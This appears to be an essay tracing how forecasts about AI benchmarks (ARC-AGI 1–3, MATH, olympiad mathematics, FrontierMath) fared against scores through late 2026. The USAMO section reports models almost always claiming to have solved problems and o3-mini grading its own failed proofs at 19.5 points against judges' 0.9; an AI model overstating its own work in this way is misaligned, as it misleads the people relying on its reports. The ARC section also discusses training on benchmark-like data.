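Knoop's forecast held up better. The best team in the 2024 contest scored 53.5%, and nobody won the prize for reaching 85% before the contest switched to harder puzzles. A large combination of entries would have scored 81%. ARC-AGI-1 had remained unsolved for five years, through GPT-3, GPT-4 and three rounds of public competitions before 2024. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to November 2026, shows the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tied at 98.5%.

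### ARC-AGI-2

In his post about o3, Chollet also wrote that early tests suggested o3 might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The foundation launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the grids but dropped puzzles that had been solved by brute force. New puzzles combined several rules, changed a rule according to context, or used a shape as a symbol for something else. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version.

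The foundation reports 100% for its human panel because it tested more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The average person got 60%, well short of Chollet's 95% for smart people, though he was describing a different group.

Language models without extended reasoning scored zero at launch. ARC Prize put the o3 preview at about 4% on its cheaper setting and guessed it might reach 15–20% if someone spent thousands of dollars per puzzle. The released o3 scored about 3% a month later, and on its highest setting it mostly failed to return answers. The forecast about o3 was right as far as anyone could check.

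The makers of ARC-AGI-2 gave no date by which they expected it to be solved, but they did say that scaling alone would not solve it. The launch announcement, which Willison (2025) attributes to the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said the benchmark would expose "capability gaps that do not spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'". They also wrote on the benchmark's page that "Log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2." Log-linear scaling means that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of points. They wrote that matching people's efficiency would require new algorithms for adapting during a test, or a new kind of AI system.

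The forum post about o3 described the 3% score as clear evidence that the best models were far from human-level general intelligence. Its author expected models in two years to be "somewhat better than today, but only somewhat", and recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of progress.

Scores on that measure then rose very fast. ARC Prize's December 2025 review, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, lists 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%, and in November, still within the forum author's two years, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%.

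The contest programs, which run offline with far less computing, took about six months longer to reach 90%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, reports that the winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2026 four teams passed 85% on the fully private puzzles, and the best scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. This came two and a half years after Knoop's prediction of "years", and on harder puzzles than the ones he was talking about.

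The claim about scaling is harder to judge. The systems that beat ARC-AGI-2 were reasoning models, so no one has shown that a larger model of the older kind could have done it. But nobody at ARC Prize had said how different an algorithm must be to count as new. Dreyfus's prediction that computers would make no "significant" progress at chess was vague in the same way.

The foundation now thinks that practice on similar puzzles explains part of the models' scores. A company can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this over millions of puzzles. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation says it believes something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model's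 reasoning correctly matched green with 3 and magenta with 6, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but not how much the practice raised its score. The exposure is unsurprising, since the public puzzles had been on GitHub for years. It also points to a limit of private test sets, which can't prevent a company from training a model on a million puzzles of the same kind.

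Chollet had raised this possibility in June 2024, before there were any high scores to explain away. But it has the same weakness as the idea of a "Google-proof" sentence, because a sceptic can attribute any high score to practice unless someone has said beforehand how much practice is too much. The foundation responded by designing the private part of its next benchmark to differ from the public part.

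### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning, then use what they have learned in harder levels. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They kept 110 of the games private and made them harder than the 25 public ones.

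The foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games can be true even if most people fail some of them.

A system's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it wins. If h is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level, and a is the number the system used, its score for that level is

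S = (h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1 for beating the baseline and a zero for levels it doesn't complete. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so being very quick on easy levels doesn't make up for failing hard ones.

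At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April paper uses roughly the median player among those who completed the level, which is easier to match. The change made little difference to the first results, since every leading model scored below 1% with either baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the paper, 0.5%.

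This time Chollet did predict how long the test would last, giving it "about one year" in a post on X in February 2026, before the launch. He also warned that scores would rise quickly if the big companies targeted it directly. The forecast was bold, since the best models scored almost nothing on the benchmark, but the test did not last that long.

Scores were low at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The foundation reviewed 160 recorded games to find out why. The models often identified what a key did, such as rotating an object, but not how that would help them win. They also treated new games as if they were old ones. For example, GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did,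 then got stuck on the second because it kept using that theory.

By June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on 9 July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and ARC Prize published two very different scores for it.

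### Two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one it calls the provider adapter. The model and the semi-private games were the same, but the harnesses differed in what the model could remember between moves.

The standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes in its visible replies. The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when a game gets long. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

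| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered, and even the lowest score was 34 points above the best score in the standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On games the model solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

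OpenAI announced an "AGI era" based on the higher figure, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. News reports, including TNW's own, then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW later pointed out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in under two months.

When it launched the benchmark, the foundation had said it would not use harnesses for official scores, because people can build the solution into the software. Researchers at Duke University had written a harness after studying three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored zero with and without it. A score achieved with such a harness reflects its designers' cleverness as well as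 the model's, and may not carry over to a new game. Chollet argued on X that ordinary people need no special help with these games, so a generally intelligent system shouldn't need any either.

That objection works well against the Duke harness but is much weaker against the adapter. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, and any developer can use the same features for any task. It mainly keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and every human player could remember their own. In this respect the standard harness is the less natural test, and TNW's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. The April paper had predicted that companies would build the most general ideas from harnesses into their own products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

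The foundation still has a fair reason to keep the standard harness. It tests every company's model under the same conditions, and others can read everything the model carries forward. With the adapter, nobody outside OpenAI can see that information. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them. It had already changed its standard conditions slightly in about June, when it reworded the instructions to invite models to leave themselves notes.

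Whether ARC-AGI-3 lasted depends on the choice of harness. The benchmark can still separate the best systems at a score of 62.7%, but not at 99.9%. Astra's 62.7% could reflect extra actions rather than failed games. A system would score about 63% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline in 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest.

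The gap also casts doubt on whether the launch scores of "below 1%" measured how far models were from human adaptability, as many people assumed. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard harness, cleared every level in one built by Nvidia. Nvidia may have put some knowledge of the games into its harness, so this is weaker evidence than the Astra result. But it suggests that the low scores partly reflected poor memory between moves, which engineers could fix without making the model more intelligent.

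By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, which Faisal says it did with a provider adapter. In ARC Prize's table, which doesn't list the harnesses used, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. The winning team in the offline contest scored 72.56%.

### Fewer actions than people

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation's staff also expected that action efficiency "would remain a dividing line between humans and AI". They thought that even a system that could win would probably need to explore much more than a person. This prediction was closely related to the main point of Chollet's 2019 argument, since the number of actions measures how much experience a system needs to learn something new.

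The prediction proved wrong within six months. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize reported this prominently and accepted that Astra had passed human parity on the measure ARC Prize itself had chosen. It added that brute-force systems still need many more actions than people. The leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person.

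The comparison may favor Astra. The foundation paid its players for each game they completed, no matter how many actions they took, so they had little reason to stop and plan. The action count also leaves out thinking, and Astra could write thousands of words before pressing a key. People still cost much less than Astra, whose maximum-effort run with the adapter cost about $315 per game, while a person's attempt cost the foundation about $13.

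These points don't make the prediction correct, because the foundation had considered them when it designed the score. It deliberately left out internal computation to compare how much experience people and machines need. The baseline includes only players who finished the level, so it is harder to beat than an average person's performance.

### Benchmarks meant to be replaced

ARC Prize's reply to these results is that it always meant to replace each version, and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". After the Astra result, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

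ARC's makers are wrongly accused of moving the goalposts on whether passing it shows general intelligence. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that even a legitimate solution to ARC wouldn't necessarily be AGI. He said it again when o3 passed, and the foundation repeated it at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. The position is also consistent, since a test can reveal a lack of general intelligence without showing its presence.

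But the reply doesn't account for the forecasts, because planning to replace a benchmark is different from expecting to need a replacement so soon. The first version lasted five years, the second was at 89.2% within 15 months, and the third lasted a little over five months if the adapter counts. Chollet's doubt about 80% in a year, his "about one year" for ARC-AGI-3 and the foundation's expectation about action efficiency all underestimated AI progress. The claim that larger models alone would not be enough did hold up, but it was about method and didn't predict how long the puzzles would last.

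If every version is meant to be solved, it is hard to see what result could count against the series as a whole. Chollet gave one answer in his December 2024 post, where he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The foundation says it is looking at how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) in the next generation of benchmarks. Most ordinary people would find those hard too. The foundation hasn't said that it has run out of easy tasks that AI fails, and it may well find more, but a benchmark built around innovation could no longer test Chollet's criterion.

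## School and olympiad mathematics

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. It estimated that language models would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to get 40% of the problems right. The biggest model tested, the largest version of GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, or about 10¹¹.

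One MATH problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. A program checks only the final answer, which here is seven. The best model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters that the team had first trained on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises, got 6.9%. Six university students tried 20 problems each, by hand, in an hour. One student, who disliked mathematics, got eight right, and that score is the 40% in the estimate. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18 right and missed the other two through arithmetic mistakes.

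### Where 10³⁵ came from

The paper doesn't show the calculation, but two of its results are enough to reproduce it. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. On a log-linear trend, each tenfold increase in size therefore adds

b = (6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀(15) ≈ 1.28 points.

Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes 33.1 points. At 1.28 points per tenfold increase, that requires about 26 tenfold increases. Multiplying 1.5 billion by 10²⁶ gives roughly 10³⁵.

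The arithmetic is correct, but small changes in the data move the estimate a lot. The line is based on little more than a tenfold increase in model size and extends across 26 more tenfold increases. Fitting all four sizes of GPT-2 that the team tested gives about 10³⁶ parameters. The 1.5-point difference also has a sampling error of about half a point, if the two scores are treated as independent, and moving it by that much in either direction gives anything from 10²⁹ to 10⁴⁷. Nobody could build a model of any of these sizes, so the conclusion that size alone was hopeless didn't depend on the exact number, but it did assume that only size would change.

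Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that, if scaling trends continued, bigger versions of existing models would not solve the MATH benchmark "in the foreseeable future" and progress would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". Their own experiments had already shown that factors other than model size mattered a great deal, since the extra exercises helped a small model about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters.

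### Minerva

Fifteen months later, in June 2022, a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3%. Forecasters in a paid contest had expected less than 13% by then. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022).

PaLM scored 8.8%, close to the 2021 trend line's prediction of about 10% for a model of that size. The pessimism about size was therefore roughly right, though the comparison is loose because PaLM had not been trained on the extra exercises. The team then trained PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, cleaned so that the formulas stayed intact, which raised its score to 33.6%.

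Minerva also wrote out its working before answering, following four worked examples in its prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried written-out steps in 2021 and found that they lowered GPT-2's score from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake led to errors in the later steps. They suggested that written steps might help once models made fewer such mistakes, and by 2022 models could use them.

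The rest of the gain came from majority voting. Minerva wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the team took the most common final answer. This works because wrong solutions tend to be spread across many different answers. If a model reaches the correct answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, one attempt will usually fail but the vote will almost always succeed.

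A smaller Minerva, with 62 billion parameters and 256 votes per problem, scored 43.4%. It passed 40% with about a third as many parameters as GPT-3, which already existed when the 2021 paper came out. The assumed slope had been measured with one kind of training and one way of answering, and it no longer applied when both changed.

It is less clear whether the claim about algorithms failed. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the training data their main novelty, and the 2021 team had already tried both mathematical training text and written-out solution steps. If making these methods work on a larger model counts as an algorithmic advance, the claim was true, but it was not a reason to expect a long wait.

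By mid-2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) had called MATH effectively "solved", and *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) had called it largely saturated. Neither paper states a threshold, but by their account the benchmark lasted at most about four years. Contamination probably raised scores. Balunovic and colleagues found that most models did 10–20% better than expected on the 2024 AIME, a similar American contest whose problems were online. But in February 2025 they had found that reasoning models' results on old contests largely carried over to new ones, so contamination was only part of the explanation.

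### Waiting for a gold medal

MATH grades only the final answer, so a model can get full marks with bad reasoning. The IMO has six problems, each worth seven points, and contestants must prove their answers. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, which has usually taken five complete solutions and sometimes four.

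In 2019 a group of researchers led by Daniel Selsam announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which asked for an AI system that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check. The challenge had no target date. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at under 8% and over 16%, respectively.

In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver level by solving four of the six olympiad problems. Its systems took two to three days, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, while contestants get four and a half hours per session. AlphaProof, which solved most of the four, was a specialised program that wrote formal proofs, so its success was weak evidence of what ordinary language models could do.

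Before the 2025 olympiad, the head of Google DeepMind's olympiad team told executives to expect bronze or silver rather than gold, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). That report is second-hand and was published after the event, when low expectations would make the result more impressive. But prediction markets hadn't expected gold either, and the best published evidence that spring suggested that language models were far from that level.

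### "Proof or Bluff"

That evidence came from Petrov and colleagues, who tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release in March. The contest has the same format as the IMO and similar difficulty. Each model tried each problem four times. Two of the four judges independently graded each solution, using a marking scheme the researchers had written in advance. Every judge had either been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

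The first six models graded all scored below 5%. The best of them, DeepSeek's R1, averaged 2.0 points out of 42, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.9. The team later graded five more models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 10.3, and an updated R1, which scored 12.6. Some of the later models, including the updated R1, came out after the problems were public. Most of the points came from the two easiest problems.

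The judges found that models often skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial, or checked a pattern in small cases and then asserted that it always held. The models tended to repeat the same wrong approach in all four attempts, and they almost always claimed to have solved the problem. When o3-mini graded its own proofs using the marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave itself 19.5 points, while the judges had given it 0.9.

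Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". They called for significant advances and suggested that existing training methods might not be enough. But a writer at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought at the time that models such as o3-mini had much of the ability needed for the same contest's problems, and that minor improvements could probably enable them to solve these problems. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an enhanced version of Gemini, had solved one of the contest's harder problems.

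### Gold in July

On 21 July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had scored 35 out of 42 at that month's IMO, enough for gold. OpenAI had already announced the same score for its own model. Both were general-purpose language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose, solved the first five problems and scored zero on the sixth. IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI arranged its own grading.

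Balunovic and colleagues tested public models on the same six problems and got very different results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points and GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the olympiad, scored 16.0, both below the 19 needed for bronze. Selection had already raised these scores substantially. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and picked one by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament. A judge who looked at some of the raw proofs guessed that models would have scored under 10% without this selection.

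In the same month, graders accurately reported that public models would not win bronze and that two AI systems had reached gold. The most obvious difference was that the gold-level models were unreleased. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't plan to release its model for "many months", though a Google scientist said Google's was very close to the main Gemini model already available to the public.

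Results also depended on the harness. According to the company's statement in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Google included general hints on olympiad problems in its model's instructions and gave the model access to a collection of good solutions. On the day of Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported that the public Gemini had solved five of the six problems in a pipeline that made it check and correct its own proofs. The same model had scored 13.3 in the tournament setup. That lower score was a fair measurement of the model in that setup but, as with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, it poorly predicted what the model could do in a different one.

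The problems that year also favored AI. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which run from 5 to 50 for this set. The first five problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened only one other time since 2000. The sixth, about tiling a 2025 by 2025 grid, was rated 50, and only six of 630 contestants solved it completely. The year before, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, harder than any the gold-level models solved. On this view, the gold-level models' real achievement was reliability, since each submitted one proof per problem and its proofs of the first five had no logical gaps.

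I think the argument is right that the gold was a smaller advance than it looked. If five of the six problems needed no new ability, public models were already closer to gold in March than a score of 5% suggested, and anyone who relied on those scores was misled.

Companies may also have reported their AI results selectively. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that no formal rules governed AI participation, whereas human contestants' marks are published even when they score zero. A company with a bad result could withhold it. That would bias an average of all the systems that tried, but one passing system is enough to disprove a prediction that a benchmark would stay unsolved.

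### A year later

| Contest | System | Points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | Best of the first six public models | 2.0 |
| USAMO, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| IMO, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of 32 proofs | 13.3 |
| IMO, July 2025 | GPT-5, best of 32 proofs | 16.0 |
| IMO, July 2025 | Unreleased Google and OpenAI models | 35 |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 40 |
| IMO, July 2026 | RedNote's and Huawei's models | 42 |

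OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USAMO on MathArena's leaderboard, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter of 30 March. That equals 40 out of 42 points. A year earlier, the first six models tested had scored 2.0 points or less.

A perfect score at the IMO was the remaining milestone. Alexander Wang, a three-time gold medallist who competed in 2025, told a reporter that summer that he was "50-50" on whether AI would achieve one the next year. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026 on the problems at the IMO in Shanghai. It was the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei also announced full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

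Perfect scores were about as rare among human contestants in 2026 (seven of 666) as in 2025 (five of 630), so an easier exam is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### What a low score can predict

"Proof or Bluff" measured models' performance well. It used new problems and expert graders, and nobody has shown that its scores were wrong. Its conclusion about "current" models was also literally true, much like Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could yet play amateur chess. The mistake was to infer from a near-zero score that models were far from solving such problems.

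A simplified model of a proof shows why this goes wrong. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a complete proof is p²⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a complete proof |
|---|---|
| 85% | 4% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that gets each step right 85% of the time would score very badly under olympiad marking, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would score very well. Graders give some partial credit, and mistakes are not independent, but a modest gain in accuracy per step can still raise scores sharply on any task that needs many correct steps in a row. This includes MATH, where extending a straight line through scores of 5% and 7% could not have predicted the steep rise in accuracy once models could carry a calculation through to the end.

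The same score of 4% could also come from a model that lacks a necessary idea and will keep failing however carefully it works. A forecaster has to look at the mistakes to tell these cases apart. In March 2025, most models were already good at algebra and arithmetic, which supported Epoch AI's reading, but they also tended to repeat one wrong strategy, which supported Petrov and colleagues. Neither side could have settled the question from that one contest.

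Earlier trends in answer-only scores were more informative. On the February 2025 edition of HMMT, a university-run contest that asks only for final answers, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%. Reasoning models then raised the best score rapidly, to above 90% by autumn 2025. The speed of the early gains was already a reason in March 2025 to expect that proofs would follow. This was not guaranteed, because training can reward a correct final answer automatically, and nobody had an equally reliable way to reward a correct proof.

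## Research mathematics and expert-written exams

Olympiad problems require ingenuity but little knowledge beyond school mathematics, while research requires advanced knowledge as well. In 2024, when the leading models scored too high on MATH for it to separate them well, Epoch AI recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write problems closer to research for a new benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch AI wanted a test that models would not saturate so quickly, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news article on the benchmark's history. When FrontierMath came out on 7 November 2024, no model solved even 2% of it.

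### Answers that a computer can check

The first 300 FrontierMath problems came in three tiers. Tier 1 is about as hard as olympiad or difficult undergraduate work, Tier 2 needs graduate training, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems that doctoral students meet early on. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest ones several days. *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, an article from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, reports that writers earned up to $1,000 per problem. They submitted their problems through the messaging app Signal to keep them off the open web and out of training data.

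A model can run code while it works, and it answers by writing a short Python function that returns a number or a symbolic expression. A program compares the result with the stored answer and awards one point or none, with no credit for reasoning.

Most FrontierMath answers are very large integers or complicated expressions, so random guessing scores about zero. A bigger danger is that a model computes a few small cases, spots a pattern and extends it without proof, which mathematicians jokingly call "engineer's induction". Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who blogs as vEnhance, thought the organisers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems that could be solved this way. The blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* was more cautious. Its author's own tests of models had given different results from FrontierMath, and the author suspected the main reason was FrontierMath's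 use of problems with short, checkable answers.

### What the mathematicians expected

Epoch AI showed some of the FrontierMath problems to Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, who have both won the Fields Medal. Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought the only way to solve them in the near term, without a real expert in the area, was to use "a semi-expert like a graduate student in a related field", maybe with the help of AI and algebra software (quoted in full in Creative Collaboration, *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike*, 2024). Wolf (2025) reports second-hand, in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, that Tao also predicted the Tier 3 problems would "resist AIs for several years".

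In separate interviews, Epoch AI asked Tao, Gowers, Chen and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, when AI might automate mathematical research. That is a much harder task than answering FrontierMath questions, so their replies are not forecasts of how long the benchmark would last. But all four agreed that full automation was possible in principle, which shows that they were not dismissive of AI.

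Borcherds gave the most specific forecast. He was sure that AI would not overtake people at research within a year and almost sure that it would within 100, so he guessed "about ten years or so." He gave little weight to mathematicians who thought AI would always lack some necessary understanding, because strong chess players had told him the same about chess 20 or 30 years earlier. Gowers expected AI to eventually do everything a mathematician does, but gave no date. Chen thought language models would be very good at proposing conjectures, but noted that specialised fields offer little material to train on.

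Tao doubted that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, and thought full automation might be possible within ten if someone funded it like the Manhattan Project. The three or four years have not yet passed, but his doubt already looks questionable. GPT-6 Astra, working without human guidance, resolved two of the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom.

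### The first three tiers

In December 2024, a month after the launch, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3. Epoch AI later ran its own test of o3 and got a lower score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Elliot Glazer, the mathematician who led the project, commented under the blog post mentioned above that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. OpenAI's score was therefore higher than what a customer could get from o3 months later.

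Scores then climbed steadily. The best at each stage, with two different models in the October row, were roughly these:

| | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2025 | o4-mini | 20% | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 29% | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026, corrected problems | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |

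In October 2025 the best single run on FrontierMath scored 29%, but that understated what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counted every problem that any model had solved in any run and found 165 out of 290, or 57%. Epoch AI reasoned that if a model can find the right idea once, further training can probably make it do so reliably. This reasoning holds only for a test where lucky guesses are very rare.

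The researchers also ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. The share of problems it had solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%, but each doubling of the runs added less than the one before. They then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. From this they estimated that no amount of repetition would take that year's models past 70%. After allowing for a 10% error rate in the benchmark, they concluded that about a fifth of the problems were probably out of reach for those models.

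Epoch AI had projected from past trends that some model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. That came true on 12 June, when Epoch published a score of 87% for Claude Fable 5, though on corrected problems. This forecast was much better than most of those based on how hard the problems looked.

By then, 19 months had passed since Tao's prediction, less than the "several years" he had expected. The 87% covers three tiers, so the score on Tier 3 alone, which Tao was talking about, may have been lower. But the same model scored 88% on a fourth tier that Epoch AI had designed to be harder than the third.

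### A tier built to resist AI

Epoch AI began collecting Tier 4 problems when reasoning models started to do well on the first three tiers. At first, many mathematicians thought the emails offering money for problems weren't credible, or didn't want the money, according to *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025). To collect problems faster, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to Berkeley for the weekend of 17 and 18 May 2025, to work on problems that its *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* described as "resistant to foreseeable AI".

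Five judges, each responsible for a field, were to give an award for the best problem. They would consider its originality, the depth of its solution and, according to Epoch AI, how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI. Experts rarely make such predictions about individual problems.

Ken Ono, a number theorist and one of the judges, gave o4-mini what he considered a good doctoral-level problem, one that experts in his field would recognise as an open question. It produced a solution in about ten minutes. "I was not prepared to be contending with an LLM like this," he said in Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Authors earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini couldn't solve, and the group found ten over the weekend.

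This way of choosing problems partly explains the low scores at launch. If authors discard or rework every problem a model can solve, that model and similar ones will do badly on the rest, even if they are close to solving them. o4-mini's score of 6% in July 2025 (three of 48 problems) was therefore weak evidence that later models would need years. 量子位 notes that even the few solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified.

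Even so, Epoch AI wrote on its web page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Igor Pak, the judge for combinatorics, thought some problems "will be solved within 5, 10 years" but that AI "might not be able to solve" others "for the next 50 years", according to Wolf.

Bartosz Naskręcki, a Polish mathematician who wrote one of the problems, expected much faster progress. On 11 September 2025, when AI systems had solved four of the 50, Research in Poland (2025) quoted his prediction: "In just two to three years, the AI will saturate this benchmark". By "saturate" he meant answer most of the problems correctly. He added that a model that could do this would be "a truly good mathematician".

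### The last problems to fall

Naskręcki's own problem was the first to be solved. He had put his years of expertise into it, the solution filled 13 dense pages, and he thought a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month just to find an approach. GPT-5.4 solved it in one of 11 attempts. NDTV's *"Deeply Impressed": Polish Researcher Stunned After AI Cracks 20-Year Math Problem* reports that he called the model's solution "very nice, clean" and almost human. He did not retract his view of what such a result would mean.

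One success in 11 can be the first step in an unsolved problem becoming routine. By then models had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In another case, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Keeping a problem unpublished protects its answer, but the ideas behind it may already be in print. An author who underestimates what is in the literature will overestimate how long the problem will stay unsolved.

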